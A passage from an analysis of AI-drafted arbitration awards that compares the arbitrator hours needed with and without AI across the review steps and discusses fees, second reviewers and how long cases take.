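| Read the file and list the arguments | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Research the law | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Decide the issues and calculate | 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Check the draft | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Write or edit the award | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 20 | 4 | 17 |

On these assumptions, a quick review saves 80% of the arbitrator's time and the full protocol saves 15%. The protocol saves time only on writing, and checking the draft uses up half of that gain. If writing the award without AI took twelve hours instead of eight, and editing and checking still took five, the protocol's saving would rise to 29%. If writing took only five hours, the saving would disappear. An AI draft may therefore save the least time on small claims with short awards, although institutions have begun with small claims.

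An arbitrator could recover some time by using AI to search the file during the first two steps. If we also assume that this saves two hours, the total would fall to 15 hours and the saving would rise to 25%. The risk of anchoring would be small as long as the software returned documents without proposing an answer, but the arbitrator would still have to read the exhibits and could not rely on the search to find them all.

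A second reviewer would use up the time saved by using AI. Independently repeating the first three steps would add 12 hours and bring the total to 29, compared with 20 without AI. Even a three-hour check limited to authorities, exhibits and sums would bring the full protocol to 20 hours, the same as without AI.

The fee is a bigger problem than the hours. Even if the arbitrator received the AAA-ICDR's entire $2,500 fee, a seventeen-hour review would pay about $147 an hour, compared with $625 for a four-hour review. An institution that wants the longer review has to pay for it. Its users will also press it to skip steps, since 54% of respondents in the Queen Mary survey named saving time as the biggest reason to use AI, according to Mondaq.

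The promised reduction in the length of the case could hold up better than the reduction in the arbitrator's work. If the institution appointed the arbitrator at the start, the arbitrator could read each submission as it arrived and finish the first three steps soon after the last submission. Only the five hours of checking and editing would then have to fit into the final five business days. The parties would still get their award sooner, but they would pay for nearly as many hours of an arbitrator's time as without AI.
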